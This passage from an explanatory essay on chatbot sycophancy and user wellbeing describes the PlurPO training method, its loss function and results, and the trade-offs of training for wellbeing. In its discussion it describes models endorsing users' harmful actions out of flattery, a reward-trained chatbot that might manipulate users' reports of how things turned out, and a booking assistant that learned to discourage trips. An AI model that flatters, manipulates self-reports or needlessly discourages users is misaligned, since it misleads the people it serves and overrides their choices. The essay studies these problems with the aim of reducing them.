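The delayed question needs a lot of answers because one conversation has little influence on someone's life. If a new version raised the share of people without regrets from 70% to 71%, a company would need about 33,000 answers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If one person in twenty responded, it would have to ask roughly 660,000 people per version. OpenAI could do that, but a small companion app could not. People who had quit in disgust would also be among the least likely to answer.

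*Position* is a proposal and does not report a trial. Researchers have, however, built and tested a method that trains a model to consider people other than the user. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, call it PlurPO. It works in five steps:

1. A frozen copy of the model reads a user's dilemma and lists other people whom the advice could affect, then keeps the three most relevant. For a researcher who wanted AI to write their conference reviews, it kept the papers' authors, the organiser overseeing the reviews and the researcher's partner.
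2. The model in training drafts ten replies, some of them from the other people's points of view. Without these, nearly every draft might side with the user.
3. The frozen copy labels each draft as endorsing the user's action or pushing back. It then plays each affected person, and the user, and decides whether each would accept or veto that stance.
4. The method pairs drafts that everyone accepted with drafts that at least one person vetoed.
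5. Training makes the accepted draft in each pair more likely and the vetoed one less likely. The process then repeats with new drafts.

The last step minimises the following quantity for each pair:

loss = −log σ(β(a − v)) − α × m

Here a and v are the increases in the log-probability of the accepted and vetoed drafts since training began, and σ converts their weighted difference into a number between 0 and 1. The first term starts at 0.69. If the accepted draft becomes twice as likely and the vetoed one half as likely, it falls to 0.22 when β is 1. The second term rewards a high average log-probability, m, for the words of the accepted draft. This discourages solutions in which both drafts become less likely and the vetoed draft's probability just falls faster.

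| Test | Before | After | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses a harmful action | 34.4% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Clears a Reddit poster whom other users blamed | 75.0% | 34.1% | 0% |
| Clears both sides when each tells the same story | 62.9% | 26.6% | 0% |
| Distance from human endorsement rate on general advice | 17.8 points | 8.0 points | 0 points |

These are large improvements, though the model also became more likely to blame Reddit posters whom other users had cleared. The researchers trained a separate version for each test on similar material, so its performance on other kinds of conversation is less certain. Most of the models were small, and no experiment has tested them with users. The method also works only if the conversation affects somebody else. It might do little for a user who is losing sleep over a worthless theory of physics, because the list may not include anyone who would object,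 such as an author or partner.

### Who decides what is good for the user

The "diverse preferences" in PlurPO come from one model simulating other people, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that it may reproduce stereotypes. Their targets come partly from Reddit users, whose norms not everyone shares. Training for wellbeing raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. One person may regret leaving a secure job while another regrets staying, and a company that chooses a questionnaire to measure wellbeing is taking a position on what a good life involves.

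*Position* answers the charge of paternalism by making the mode optional, requiring the chatbot to explain its objections and letting users overrule it. The paper acknowledges that default settings and labels would still steer people. Making the mode optional also limits its reach, because the users who most want flattery have the least reason to switch it on.

To measure wellbeing, companies would have to ask users about their relationships, regrets and moods, and link the answers to their conversations. *Position* calls for voluntary, minimal data collection. A company that sells advertisements would still gain an unusually intimate record, so users would need assurance that it used the answers only to measure wellbeing.

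The new measure could also fail as engagement does. A chatbot rewarded for low regret might talk people out of every risky decision, much as the simulated booking assistant learned to discourage trips. It might also persuade them that things had turned out well. Follow-up questions are safer for checking a model trained in some other way, because that training is less likely to teach the model to influence the answers. *Position* suggests using them for evaluation first, and for training only once researchers have validated them.

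### What a company could adopt without losing users

Some changes may cost a company very little. It could let users leave when they say goodbye, stop rewarding sheer conversation length and send fewer trivial notifications. Chai's retention results and Facebook's notification experiment suggest that the last two changes might even bring more people back. An optional wellbeing mode would leave the default product unchanged for users who don't turn it on.

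Reducing sycophancy is riskier for a company, because people preferred flattery in experiments and users protested over GPT-5. A company could lower the risk by having its chatbot give the same honest verdict in more tactful words, but nobody has tested whether users would stay.

Age limits are the hardest measure for one company to adopt alone, because a teenager who is turned away can open a rival's app within minutes. A rule that covers every company removes much of that disadvantage. The European Commission's proposed EU KIDS Act, presented in September 2026, would impose obligations on chatbots and companion apps as well as social media, though Galissaire notes that it sets a clear minimum age only for social media. Meta's settlement with the states addresses the same problem by making part of the payment depend on what Meta's rivals do.
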